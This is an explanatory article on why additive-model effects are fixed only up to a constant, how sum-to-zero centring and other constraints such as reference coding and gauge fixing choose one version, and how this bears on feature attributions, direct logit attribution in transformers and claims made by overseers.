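# Sum-to-zero constraints and the meaning of attributions to features and model components

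## What are effects, attributions and identifiability?

An attribution is a number that represents how much one part of a model, or one item of its input, contributed to one output. A lender might tell an applicant that a long credit history contributed +0.4 to her score. A researcher might find that one unit inside a language model contributed 0.2 to the score of the next word. Attributions come most naturally from models that compute their output as a sum, because each term looks like a contribution. But a constant can move from one term to another without changing any prediction. Statisticians usually respond by requiring each term to average zero over a chosen population of cases, which is called a sum-to-zero constraint or centring.

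### Additive models

An additive model computes a score from an intercept plus one function per feature, a feature being a single measured input such as age or blood pressure:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the feature values of one case, β₀ is the intercept, and fᵢ is the effect of feature i, the function that turns the feature's value into its part of the score. Much of the literature calls fᵢ a "shape function". Linear regression is the special case in which every effect is a straight line. Some additive models also include functions of two features, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), so that age, for example, can matter differently at different blood pressures.

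*Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) introduced the general form, replacing the straight lines of existing regression models with smooth curves estimated from the data. Its definition requires each curve to average zero. Three families are now common, and they differ in how they build the curves. Classical versions use smoothing splines, which are polynomial pieces joined without kinks, and fit them by backfitting, a procedure that refits each feature's effect in turn to what the other effects leave unexplained. The Explainable Boosting Machine, according to InterpretML's documentation, builds each effect from many small decision trees, training on one feature at a time with a very low learning rate. After training, each effect works as a lookup table that maps the feature's value to a contribution. Neural additive models, proposed in the paper of that name (Agarwal,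 Melnick and colleagues, 2020), give each feature its own small neural network and train all the networks together.

The restriction to sums reduces accuracy less than one might expect. In predicting deaths in intensive care, Agarwal and colleagues' model scored 0.830 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.844 for boosted trees, which can combine features in any way, and 0.791 for logistic regression. The restriction also lets a reader see the whole model by plotting every effect. Agarwal and colleagues call these plots an "exact description" of how the model computes a prediction, in contrast to methods that approximate a model after the fact. Other descriptions of the same model may be equally exact.

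### Logits and softmax

For a quantity such as a house price, the score F(x) can serve directly as the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the usual choice is to let the score equal the log-odds:

F(x) = log(p / (1 − p))

This quantity is the logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of one half, and a positive logit means the outcome is more likely than not. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) gives a worked example with an additive model of survival on the Titanic, whose terms are all functions of feature pairs. For one passenger, who died, the intercept is −0.010 and the three terms are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. The logit is therefore about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13 per cent chance of survival.

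Contributions add up on the logit scale but not on the probability scale. Raising a logit by 0.4 always multiplies the odds by about 1.5, but it raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 60 per cent and a probability of 95 per cent only to about 97 per cent.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, the model computes one logit for each, and "logit" then simply means the raw score for an outcome before scores become probabilities. The softmax function does the conversion. If the logits are z₁ to zₘ, the probability of outcome k is

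pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three outcomes give probabilities of roughly 67, 24 and 9 per cent. An additive model with several outcomes needs an intercept and a set of effects for each outcome. The lookup tables in InterpretML's *EBM Internals* therefore hold one number per outcome in every row. One row in the worked example contains −0.66, 1.57 and −1.00.

### Sums inside a transformer

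Language models choose among outcomes in the same way, but their outcomes are many thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words). Nearly all are transformers, which represent each position in a text by a long vector of numbers and update that vector layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Heads, MLPs, whole layers and single neurons are all components, which are internal parts of the network rather than features of its input.

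What makes transformers relevant here is that components add to the vector and do not overwrite it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the standard account of this running sum, the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's initial vector, or embedding, plus the outputs of all earlier layers. They also showed that a layer's heads contribute separately. The usual presentation stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but cutting the matrix into one block per head gives the same answer as a plain sum. At the end of the network, then, the stream h at the last position is

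h = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

where h₀ is the embedding and Δⱼ is the vector that component j adds. In a one-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs, like the one in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), the list is short: the embedding and one vector per head.

To get the logit of a token t, the model takes the dot product of h with a fixed vector u(t) that belongs to that token. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so the logit splits too:

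z(t) = u(t)·h₀ + u(t)·Δ₁ + … + u(t)·Δₙ

Direct logit attribution reads component j's contribution to token t off this line:

DLA(j, t) = u(t)·Δⱼ

The formula omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before the dot product. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) also omit it when they set out the method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. They split each head's contribution further, by the stretch of text it came from, and looked for heads through which a user's message contributed more than a conflicting system instruction. They then strengthened the instruction's share and weakened the message's. On tests with conflicting instructions, models that had obeyed the system instruction less than 18 per cent of the time obeyed it up to 92 per cent of the time after the edit.

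Attributions can account for a model's output very precisely. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how three language models, each with three to four billion parameters, label a sentence after seeing a dozen labelled examples. On every prompt, the contributions of all heads and MLPs added up to the model's logit to within 0.05 nats (the natural unit for logits). No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so at least seven heads were needed to produce an answer worth 1.3 nats.

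Model components are only partly like the effects in an additive model. An effect depends on only one feature, whereas a component's output depends on the whole prompt and on what earlier components have added to the residual stream. Direct logit attribution counts only what the component adds to the final sum, not any influence it has through later components.

Ablation is an experiment in which the researcher replaces a component's output with another value, such as zero or its average over many prompts, and records how the model's output changes. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) combines ablation with direct logit attribution on a model that places digits in a grid of rows, columns and boxes. Direct logit attribution showed that one head lowered the logits of digits already present in its columns. Replacing that head's output with its average shifted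 the targeted logits by 1.43, compared with −0.17 for the controls.

### Identifiability and two kinds of ambiguity

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) applies the idea to explanations of neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the agreed standards. In both cases, identifiability depends on what we take as given, which might be a data set or the model's full input-output function, meaning its output for every possible input. This choice matters because it separates two problems that are easily confused.

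Decomposition ambiguity arises when there are several ways to split one known function into parts. Take these two pairs of effects:

f₁(x₁) = 2x₁ and f₂(x₂) = x₂ + 3

f₁(x₁) = 2x₁ + 3 and f₂(x₂) = x₂

Both pairs add up to 2x₁ + x₂ + 3 for every input whatsoever. Estimation ambiguity arises when several different functions fit the same data about equally well. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ happen to be equal in every recorded case, and compare

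F(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁

F(x₁, x₂) = 2x₂

These two functions agree on every recorded case, but they differ on a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where one predicts 2 and the other 0. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) make the same distinction in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, between ambiguity from observing only a sum and ambiguity from features that move together. Identical features are their extreme case of the second kind, and they point out that a fitting procedure that must choose one of the two will choose arbitrarily.

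A new observation can resolve estimation ambiguity if x₁ and x₂ differ in it, but more cases in which they agree don't help. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the general point that non-identifiability is a limit on what a given kind of evidence can establish and should not be mistaken for a shortage of training examples. No observation can resolve decomposition ambiguity, because the rival versions always make the same predictions. Choosing between them requires a convention, such as centring. An unusual decomposition may misdescribe what each part does without causing the prediction errors that a wrong function eventually would.

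Both problems occur in neural networks. Gao and Gao encountered decomposition ambiguity when they fitted a formula for how strongly certain heads attend to the relevant examples in a prompt. The formula has three constants per head, but two of them enter only through their sum, so the data cannot determine them separately. Méloux and colleagues trained a very small network to compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on" without error and then searched it exhaustively. Although every weight was known, they found many sub-networks that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single sub-network. Estimation ambiguity appears between networks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input.

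*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives non-identifiability as the cause of a range of fragile findings in the field, such as explanations that fail on new data and results that change with small design choices. It also cautions that researchers have not yet set up interpretability as a formal problem of statistical inference, so "identifiable" is still an analogy when applied to most explanations of networks.

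### Oversight and the claims it rests on

Oversight here means a person or body checking what a model relies on, explaining one of its decisions, or predicting and correcting its behaviour. The overseer may be a doctor reviewing the plots of a risk model, as one did for Agarwal and colleagues, a lender who must explain a decision to an applicant, a regulator, or a safety team at an AI company. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour as the aims of research into network internals.

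These people act on claims that they take the number to support, and Mukundan and colleagues argue that each such claim needs its own justification. In their example, a model accurately forecasts how long employees stay, and an employer reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence. The forecast's accuracy does not support that reading. An overseer may draw four kinds of claim from the same chart of attributions.

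| Kind of claim | What the overseer says | What it asserts about an additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | "Moving this feature from a to b changes the score by so much." | the value of fᵢ(b) − fᵢ(a) |
| Level | "This feature contributed +0.4." | fᵢ(xᵢ) = 0.4 for this case |
| Ranking | "This was the main reason." | fᵢ(xᵢ) is larger in size than every other effect for this case |
| Non-use | "The model ignores this feature." | F(x) stays the same whatever value xᵢ takes |

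A contrast compares two inputs. Agarwal and colleagues compare applicants along one curve when they read from their credit model that a longer history means a better score. Experiments on components often yield contrasts too. Gao and Gao replaced one example sentence in a prompt with a sentence of the opposite class, kept the original label, and found that the model's preference for the right answer fell by 2.87 nats.

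Level claims concern a single case and are probably the most common. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) explicitly reasons that, since each effect depends on one feature and the effects add up to the output, the value of an effect counts as that feature's contribution. Charts that break one applicant's credit score into a bar per feature rely on the same inference, as does any statement that a head contributed 0.2 nats.

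A ranking depends only on the order of the bars. InterpretML recommends sorting the contributions to show which features "had the most impact on any individual prediction", and a lender who must give one reason for a refusal will name the feature ranked first.

Non-use is the broadest of the four claims because it covers every input. Overseers want this assurance about a feature that a law or policy forbids. Gao and Gao make such a claim about language models when they conclude that, of everything a model may store about an example sentence, only its class affects the answer. Their evidence is a control experiment in which replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed the answer by 0.08 nats.

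## Why are effects fixed only up to a constant, and how does sum-to-zero fix them?

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features, income and debt, with an intercept of 0. Low income adds 0 to the score, middle income adds 1 and high income adds 3. Low debt adds 0 and high debt adds −2. An applicant with middle income and high debt scores 0 + 1 − 2 = −1.

Adding 5 to each income value and subtracting 5 from each debt value leaves every applicant's score unchanged, because the two fives cancel. Income now contributes 5, 6 or 8, and debt contributes −5 or −7, so the same applicant still scores 0 + 6 − 7 = −1. The lender treats her the same either way, but a chart of her score would show +1 for income under the original version and +6 under the shifted one.

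The cancellation works for any constant c and any two effects:

[f₁(x₁) + c] + [f₂(x₂) − c] = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂)

More generally, each of the p effects can receive its own constant, provided that the intercept falls by their total:

gᵢ(xᵢ) = fᵢ(xᵢ) + cᵢ and β₀′ = β₀ − (c₁ + … + cₚ)

This is decomposition ambiguity, so no data can favour one version, and smoothness penalties often can't either. Many fitting methods discourage wiggly curves by penalising their derivatives, but *On Bayesian Generalized Additive Models* (2023) points out that moving a constant between effects doesn't change the derivatives or, therefore, the penalties.

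### Constants are the only freedom

Could two versions of the same model differ by more than constants? Suppose that one version has effects fᵢ and intercept β₀, that another has effects gᵢ and intercept β₀′, and that they give the same score for every combination of feature values. Pick any starting case, with values a₁ to aₚ, and change feature i alone from aᵢ to xᵢ. All the other terms stay where they are, so the score changes by fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(aᵢ) in one version and by gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(aᵢ) in the other. The scores agree before and after the change, so the two changes must be equal:

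gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(aᵢ) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(aᵢ)

Rearranging gives gᵢ(xᵢ) = fᵢ(xᵢ) + cᵢ, where cᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ) − fᵢ(aᵢ) does not depend on xᵢ. The same argument applies to each feature, and comparing the total scores then gives β₀′ = β₀ − (c₁ + … + cₚ). The two versions therefore differ only by constants, so a contrast between two values of one feature is the same in every version.

The proof changes one feature while holding the others fixed, so it works only if the resulting combination of features is possible. Suppose instead that every low-income applicant has high debt and everyone else has low debt. We can then raise the value of low income from 0 to 1 and lower the value of high debt from −2 to −3 without changing any scores, which remain −2 for low-income applicants, 1 for middle-income applicants and 3 for high-income applicants. But the contrast between middle and low income falls from 1 to 0, so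 the income effect has changed shape, and shifting the whole curve by a constant cannot restore it.

A few missing combinations are not a problem. If the only absent group were low-income applicants with low debt, we could still find the contrast between low and middle income by comparing people with high debt. Whether the condition holds also depends on what we have access to. With access to the lender's model, we can enter any combination, including ones that no real applicant has, so the proof applies in full. If we have only past records in which income and debt always change together, we also face estimation ambiguity, which centring does not remove.

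### Exactly one centred version

Sum-to-zero picks one version by requiring each effect to add up to zero over the n cases in a chosen population:

fᵢ(xᵢ⁽¹⁾) + fᵢ(xᵢ⁽²⁾) + … + fᵢ(xᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾) = 0

Here xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the value of feature i in case k. For a population described by a probability distribution, the effect must have an expected value of zero, as the lecture notes *Additive model* set out. The chosen population is the reference distribution. It is usually the data used to fit the model, but *Laplace approximation for fast Bayesian inference in generalized additive models* (2020) averages over an evenly spaced grid of feature values instead, which generally changes where the effect equals zero.

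At least one centred version always exists, because we can build it from any other. Let mᵢ be the average of fᵢ over the population. Subtract mᵢ from each effect and add all the averages to the intercept:

fᵢ*(xᵢ) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − mᵢ and β₀* = β₀ + m₁ + … + mₚ

Each new effect averages zero. No prediction changes, because the intercept absorbs exactly the amount subtracted from the effects.

There is also at most one centred version, as long as every combination of values can occur. Any two versions then differ only by constants, so gᵢ = fᵢ + cᵢ. If both are centred, averaging both sides over the population gives 0 = 0 + cᵢ, so every cᵢ is zero and the intercepts agree too.

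Suppose that 50 per cent of the lender's applicants have low income, 30 per cent middle and 20 per cent high, and that half have high debt. The average income effect is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9, and the average debt effect is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−2) = −1. Centring subtracts 0.9 from each income effect, adds 1 to each debt effect and moves the intercept to 0 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

| Term | Original | Centred over all applicants |
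|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0 | −0.1 |
| Low income | 0 | −0.9 |
| Middle income | 1 | 0.1 |
| High income | 3 | 2.1 |
| Low debt | 0 | 1 |
| High debt | −2 | −1 |
| Score with middle income and high debt | −1 | −1 |

The applicant with middle income and high debt scores −0.1 + 0.1 − 1 = −1, as before. The calculation uses only the share of applicants in each income band and the share in each debt band, so it doesn't matter whether the people with high debt are mostly poor or mostly rich.

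After centring, the intercept equals the average score in the population. In a model of house prices, this is the average predicted price. In a model that predicts a logit, it is the average logit, which generally differs from the logit of the average probability. Functions of two features need a stricter constraint, because more than constants can be moved between them and the other effects.

### Building the constraint into the fit

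The recentring above can be done after fitting any model. For a model stored as lookup tables, that means averaging each table over the cases, subtracting the average from every entry and adding it to the intercept. Methods that estimate all the coefficients together usually need the constraint during fitting. Miller (2026) explains in *Identifiability constraints* that without it the fitting problem has infinitely many solutions and becomes "pretty much impossible".

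Bayesian methods can hide the fault. They start from a prior distribution, which states how plausible each parameter value is before the data come in. *Just Another Gibbs Additive Modeller* (Wood, 2016) describes this problem in JAGS, a program that explores plausible parameter values by random simulation. JAGS requires a proper prior for every parameter, so a simulation runs even when each effect has its own redundant intercept. The user then sees slow progress and very wide uncertainty ranges, and may attribute these to limits of the data rather than to a badly formulated model.

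Some priors fix the level of each effect. *On Bayesian Generalized Additive Models* gives the example of Gaussian-process priors, which penalise the values of an effect directly and so draw each effect towards its own mean. But the level then comes only from the prior, not from the data. When the prior is vague and chosen for convenience, Wood regards the resulting identifiability as merely formal.

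Wood is also the author of mgcv, a widely used package for fitting additive models in the programming language R. The package builds each smooth effect from k fixed curves, the basis functions, with one coefficient for each:

f(x) = θ₁b₁(x) + … + θₖbₖ(x)

Let X be the matrix with one row per case and one column per basis function, so that Xθ lists the effect's values over the data. Sum-to-zero is then a single linear equation in the coefficients, 1ᵀXθ = 0, where 1 is a column of ones. Before fitting, mgcv finds a matrix Z whose k − 1 columns span all the coefficient vectors that satisfy this equation, and reparameterises the effect by writing θ = Zα. Any choice of α then gives an effect that sums to zero, so the fit needs no constraint and has one coefficient fewer.

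According to *Tail Halos* (2026), the matrix X becomes XZ, and the smoothness penalty matrix S becomes ZᵀSZ. The columns of Z come from applying a QR decomposition, a standard factorisation that produces perpendicular directions, to the column means of X.

The lender's income effect shows the idea on a small scale. It has three basis functions, each equal to 1 in one income band and 0 in the others, and their column means are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The constraint is therefore

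0.5θ(low) + 0.3θ(middle) + 0.2θ(high) = 0

which gives θ(low) = −0.6θ(middle) − 0.4θ(high). Only two free numbers remain. Setting them to 0.1 and 2.1 makes the value for low income −0.06 − 0.84 = −0.9, as in the table.

Wood's *Smoothing and basis expansions* describes a simpler method, which subtracts the mean of each column of X from that column. This shifts each basis function up or down without changing the shape of the effect. It also leaves one coefficient redundant, so Wood drops the column that varies least. The method is called "sweep and drop" in mgcv, and according to the R Project's *Prediction/Construction wrapper functions for GAM smooth terms*, it is the default in bam, the package's fitting function for large data sets.

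A penalty can also make an effect sum to zero. In *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*, Wood (2020) adds the square of the effect's sum, (1ᵀXθ)², to the penalties in the fitting objective. Ordinary smoothing penalties need a tuning parameter because a smoother curve usually fits the data less closely. This penalty doesn't need one because the intercept can absorb any shift in level, so bringing the sum to zero doesn't worsen the fit.

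Some terms do not need the constraint. The package's help page, Wood's *Identifiability constraints*, exempts smooth effects multiplied by another numerical variable z when z already makes the effect identifiable. Adding a constant c to such an effect adds c·z to the score, which an intercept cannot absorb because c·z varies from case to case. The page also exempts random effects, because their penalty already fixes their level.

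Neural networks train on small batches of data, so a single pass does not give an effect's average over the whole data set. *Structural Neural Additive Models* (Luber, Thielmann and Säfken, 2023) uses splines as the effects in a neural network and adds a layer between the basis functions and the summation. The layer keeps a running mean of each basis function's output and subtracts it on every forward pass, while a global intercept collects the constants. The model can also move its knots, the points where the pieces of a spline meet, during training. This changes the basis functions and their means, so means calculated once at the start would go out of date.

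### Why the confidence bands are narrower

A confidence band is a range drawn around an estimated effect to show how uncertain the estimate is. Its width depends on the constraint, because every constraint subtracts a number from the curve and that number is also an estimate.

The difference is easy to calculate for a straight line. Suppose an effect is linear in age, the standard error of its slope is 0.01 per year, and ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80. The centred effect at age x is the slope times (x − 50), so its standard error is 0 at age 50 and 0.3 at both ends of the range. If we instead force the line through zero at age 20, the standard error is 0 there and grows to 0.6 at age 80. The band is narrower near age 20 than with centring, but the root-mean-square standard error over the whole range doubles from about 0.17 to about 0.35.

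The same is true of curves of any shape. Consider all the curves that are plausible given the data, and let d(x) be the gap between one of them and the estimated curve. A constraint shifts this gap by some constant c. For any c, averaging over the cases and writing d̄ for the average of d(x),

average of (d(x) − c)² = average of (d(x) − d̄)² + (d̄ − c)²

Centring sets c equal to d̄, which makes the last term zero. Under any other constraint, every plausible curve for which c and d̄ differ adds to that term. Centring therefore gives the smallest possible average variance over the cases used for the sum, as long as the constraints being compared don't change the predictions. Forcing the curve through zero at a value where data are scarce increases the variance especially, because the plausible curves differ most there and the constraint carries that variation to every other point. This fits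 Wood's remark that the literature contains many simpler constraints, often with "tremendously wide" confidence intervals.

Centring makes the effect perpendicular to the intercept, so the effect contains no constant part. The narrower band does not reflect better knowledge of the model, because the uncertainty of the complete prediction is the same under either constraint. A centred band shows the uncertainty in the difference between the effect at a given age and the average effect, while a band pinned at 20 uses the effect at 20 as the reference. A reader who wants to compare someone aged 80 with someone aged 20 needs the wider band.

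Centred bands can also be too narrow. In the example, the band has zero width at age 50, although the expected outcome at that age is still uncertain. Miller, Pedersen and Simpson describe this problem in their teaching slides, along with Marra and Wood's remedy of calculating each effect's band as if that effect alone included the intercept. The seWithMean option in mgcv's plotting function does this. *Meta-Analysis of Generalized Additive Models in Neuroimaging Studies* (2020) notes that such bands typically contain the true curve at a rate closer to the stated one than bands that leave out the intercept's uncertainty.

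### Zero at a chosen value

Requiring an effect to be zero at a chosen value, fᵢ(aᵢ) = 0, also singles out one version, because two versions that differ by a constant can both be zero at aᵢ only if that constant is zero. The intercept is then the score of a case where every feature i has the value aᵢ. *Non-linear regression models for behavioral and neural data analysis* (2020) uses this constraint by default and describes making effects average to zero as useful for additive models.

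Sometimes setting the effect to zero at a chosen value suits the question better. An example on the mgcv help page has three groups whose curves differ but all start from the same level, and it sets each curve to zero at the starting point. The *Meta-Analysis* paper considers the same constraint for combining brain-imaging studies whose data cannot be shared. The studies cover different ages, so curves centred within each study have different zeros. Setting every curve to zero at the same age puts them on a common scale.

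Centring can also be impractical. In *Integrating Complex Covariate Transformations in Generalized Additive Models* (2025), the model applies a smooth effect s to a quantity it must estimate from several features. Sum-to-zero would require knowing that quantity's values before fitting, so the model uses s(0) = 0 instead.

The same problem arises with categories. Miller considers a model with an intercept and a separate coefficient for each category of one feature. Subtracting any number from the intercept and adding it to every coefficient leaves the predictions unchanged. The usual remedy in R is to absorb one category into the intercept, so that each remaining coefficient measures the difference from that category. This is called reference coding, and it corresponds to setting a curve to zero at one value. The lender's original numbers use it, with low income and low debt as the reference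 categories, so the intercept of 0 is the score of an applicant with both.

Miller also mentions leaving out the intercept and keeping every coefficient. That works for a single feature, but with two features, we can still add a constant to every income coefficient and subtract it from every debt coefficient without changing the predictions.

Effect coding, the counterpart of centring, keeps the intercept and makes the category coefficients sum to zero. *Functional Additive Mixed Models* (Scheipl, Staicu and Greven, 2013) accommodates both codings alongside smooth effects in one framework. Effect coding usually gives each category equal weight, however many cases belong to it. The lender's three income values would then average 4/3 instead of 0.9, making the effects about −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67 and the intercept about 0.33. Middle income would count slightly against an applicant, whereas centring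 over all applicants counts it slightly in her favour. Her score would still be −1.

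## What changes when the zero point changes?

Centring gives exactly one version of a model once someone has chosen the population to average over. The lender has so far averaged over all applicants. Suppose it instead averages over the people who only just passed last year, when loan officers still made the decisions by hand. Of these, 10 per cent had low income, 30 per cent middle and 60 per cent high, and 70 per cent had high debt. The average income effect in this group is 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.1, and the average debt effect is 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4. Subtracting these averages from the effects and adding them to the intercept gives a second centred version of the same model.

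| Term | Centred over all applicants | Centred over those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Low income | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| Middle income | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| High income | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Low debt | 1 | 1.4 |
| High debt | −1 | −0.6 |
| Score with middle income and high debt | −1 | −1 |

The applicant with middle income and high debt still scores −1, but her chart changes with the comparison group. Measured against all applicants, her income counts slightly in her favour (+0.1) and her debt is the main reason for the low score (−1.0). Measured against people who just passed, her income counts against her (−1.1) more than her debt does (−0.6). A lender that must by law give its main reason for refusing her would name debt if it used the first chart and income if it used the second.

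Both charts are correct. A middle income adds slightly more to the score than the average applicant's income does, and much less than the average income among people who just passed.

### Which claims survive

A claim is invariant if it stays the same under every rewriting of the model that leaves the predictions unchanged. If every combination of feature values is possible, the only such rewritings of an additive model are constant shifts. We can therefore test the overseer's four kinds of claim by adding a constant c to an effect and subtracting it from the intercept.

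| Kind of claim | Example | All applicants | Just passed | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | "High income instead of middle would add this much." | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Level | "Her income contributed this much." | +0.1 | −1.1 | No |
| Ranking | "This was the main reason for her score." | Debt | Income | No |
| Non-use | "The model ignores her postcode." | True | True | Yes |

Contrasts don't change when the zero point moves, because c appears in both values and cancels. We can also still tell when a model doesn't use a feature, because the feature's effect remains the same for everyone, although it need not be zero. If the model ignores postcode, we could write the postcode effect as +3 for everybody and lower the intercept by 3. Centring over any population turns that effect back into zero. But a zero for one person doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. In a population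 where the average income effect was 1, every middle-income applicant would get an income contribution of 0 from a model that relies heavily on income.

Changing the population is more limited than adding an arbitrary constant, because an average always lies between an effect's lowest and highest values. High debt has the lowest value of the debt effect, so no population can make it count in the applicant's favour. The contribution of middle income can be positive or negative, ranging from +1 if everyone in the population has low income to −2 if everyone has high income.

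An overseer can make a level claim invariant by naming the population used for comparison. "Her income contributed −1.1" depends on the convention, but "Her income put her 1.1 below the average for people who just passed" does not, because it compares her income effect with the average of that effect, so any added constant cancels. Naming the population also works for rankings. In every version of the model, debt is the main reason she differs from the average applicant, and income is the main reason she differs from the average person who just passed.

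Sometimes the overseer can do without a reference population by asking how the score would change if a feature changed. Whichever chart the lender has printed, moving from high to low debt would raise the applicant's score by 2, and so would moving from middle to high income.

### Importance across a population

Overseers also rank features for a model as a whole, often by the variance of each effect, which is the average squared distance between the effect and its mean. Adding a constant to an effect shifts its mean by the same amount, so the variance doesn't change. The variance still depends on the population, because the population determines how often each value occurs.

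Over all applicants, the variance is 1.29 for income and 1 for debt. Among those who just passed, the variance for income happens to be the same, while the variance for debt falls to 0.84 because fewer people differ from the majority. Income ranks first in both groups. At a branch where 80 per cent of applicants have middle income, 10 per cent have low income, 10 per cent have high income, and half have high debt, debt ranks first. The model is the same, but the variance for income is only 0.49 there because fewer applicants differ from the majority in income.

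Variance therefore can't replace a ranking for a single case. Income varies more than debt across all applicants, but debt is what sets this applicant apart from the average. Adding a constant doesn't change the variance, but it can change other overall measures. For example, the average absolute contribution of income is 0.9 in the lender's original version, and adding 5 to every income value raises it to 5.9.

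### Gauge fixing

The most developed theory of these choices comes from computational biology, where researchers predict what a molecule does from its sequence of letters. The letters may be the four bases of DNA or the twenty amino acids of proteins. In the simplest such model, the predicted activity is a constant plus one number for the letter at each position:

f(s) = θ₀ + θ₁(s₁) + θ₂(s₂) + … + θ_L(s_L)

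This is the lender's model with positions as features and letters as categories. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a term from physics, gauge freedoms, for directions in which the parameters can change without affecting any prediction. Fixing the gauge means choosing constraints that remove these freedoms, and each choice defines a gauge. An additive model has one gauge freedom per position, because adding a constant to every letter's number at that position and subtracting it from θ₀ leaves all predictions unchanged.

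Posfai and colleagues distinguish ambiguity in decomposition from ambiguity in estimation. Gauge freedoms are changes to the parameters that leave the predictions the same, while "sloppy modes" are changes that do affect the predictions but that the data constrain poorly. Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney (2025), in *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships*, trace gauge freedoms to a symmetry, which is that the letters at a position can be swapped. A model that treats all letters alike needs a parameter for each letter, one more than the predictions require. Dropping one letter's parameter removes the surplus but treats that letter differently from the others.

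Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney (2026), in *Gaugefixer*, illustrate the idea with sequences of a single letter, A or B. Suppose that A has activity 0 and B has activity 2. The parameters (θ₀, θ(A), θ(B)) = (0, 0, 2) give these activities, and so does every set of the form

(z, −z, 2 − z)

for any number z. These sets form a line, and fixing the gauge selects one point on it. The zero-sum gauge requires the letters' numbers at each position to add up to zero. Here that means −z + 2 − z = 0, so z = 1 and the parameters are (1, −1, 1). The constant is now the average activity of the two sequences, and each letter's number is its distance from that average.

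Other gauges correspond to other points on the line. The wild-type gauge assigns zero to every letter in a reference sequence, often the naturally occurring one. Posfai and colleagues also describe a maximum gauge, which uses the most active sequence as the reference, and a family of "hierarchical" gauges, in which the letters' numbers at each position average zero when weighted by their probabilities under a chosen distribution over sequences.

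| Gauge | Parameters in the one-letter example | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | (1, −1, 1) | How does this letter compare with the average over all possible sequences? |
| Wild-type, with A as the reference | (0, 0, 2) | What would this mutation do to the reference sequence? |
| Hierarchical, with A three times as likely as B | (0.5, −0.5, 1.5) | How does this letter compare with the average in this group of sequences? |
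| Maximum | (2, −2, 0) | How much activity does this letter lose compared with the best one? |

In every row, B's number exceeds A's by 2. Posfai and colleagues show the same thing in a real model of how strongly a bacterial protein binds to DNA. They plot the model's parameters in three gauges, and only the differences between letters at the same position stay constant.

The names can mislead, because the zero-sum gauge gives every letter equal weight and so corresponds to effect coding, while centring over a population of applicants corresponds to a hierarchical gauge. The zero-sum gauge is the hierarchical gauge for a uniform distribution, and the wild-type gauge is the limit in which one sequence has all the probability. Centring and reference coding therefore differ only in the distribution used.

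A fitting procedure can also set the gauge without anyone choosing it. Martí-Gómez and colleagues point out that the standard penalty on squared parameters leads to a "Euclidean" gauge, while researchers usually want to interpret their parameters in the zero-sum or wild-type gauge. In the one-letter example, the point on the line with the smallest sum of squares is (2/3, −2/3, 4/3). Its constant is neither the average activity nor the activity of either sequence. Their software, GaugeFixer, converts a fitted model's parameters to the gauge the user chooses without changing the predictions. It handles models with millions of parameters in seconds, whereas the direct matrix calculation becomes impractical above about ten thousand.

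They used it on a model that predicts how strongly bacteria translate a gene into protein from nine letters of RNA shortly before the gene's start. The motif AGGAG helps the cell's machinery attach there. For each of the motif's five possible positions, they chose a distribution that fixed AGGAG in place and randomised the other letters. The constant then gives the average activity of sequences with the motif at that position. This average was highest when the motif began 12 or 11 letters before the start and much lower at 9. Averaging over all sequences at once would have made these differences harder to see.

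Posfai and colleagues interpreted one model of the protein GB1 under four distributions. The model predicts, on a logarithmic scale, how well variants that differ at four positions bind to an antibody. Under the uniform distribution the constant is −4.68, which means that a typical random variant binds about 20 times worse than the natural protein. The other three distributions each cover a region of sequences that bind well. Every sequence in one of these regions has the amino acid glycine at position 41. Replacing that glycine typically destroys nearly all binding, and changes at the other three positions then have little further effect. A purely additive model could not produce this result, because in it swapping one amino acid for another has the same effect whatever the other amino acids are. The GB1 model also contains terms for pairs of positions, so the choice of distribution affects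 more than the zero point.

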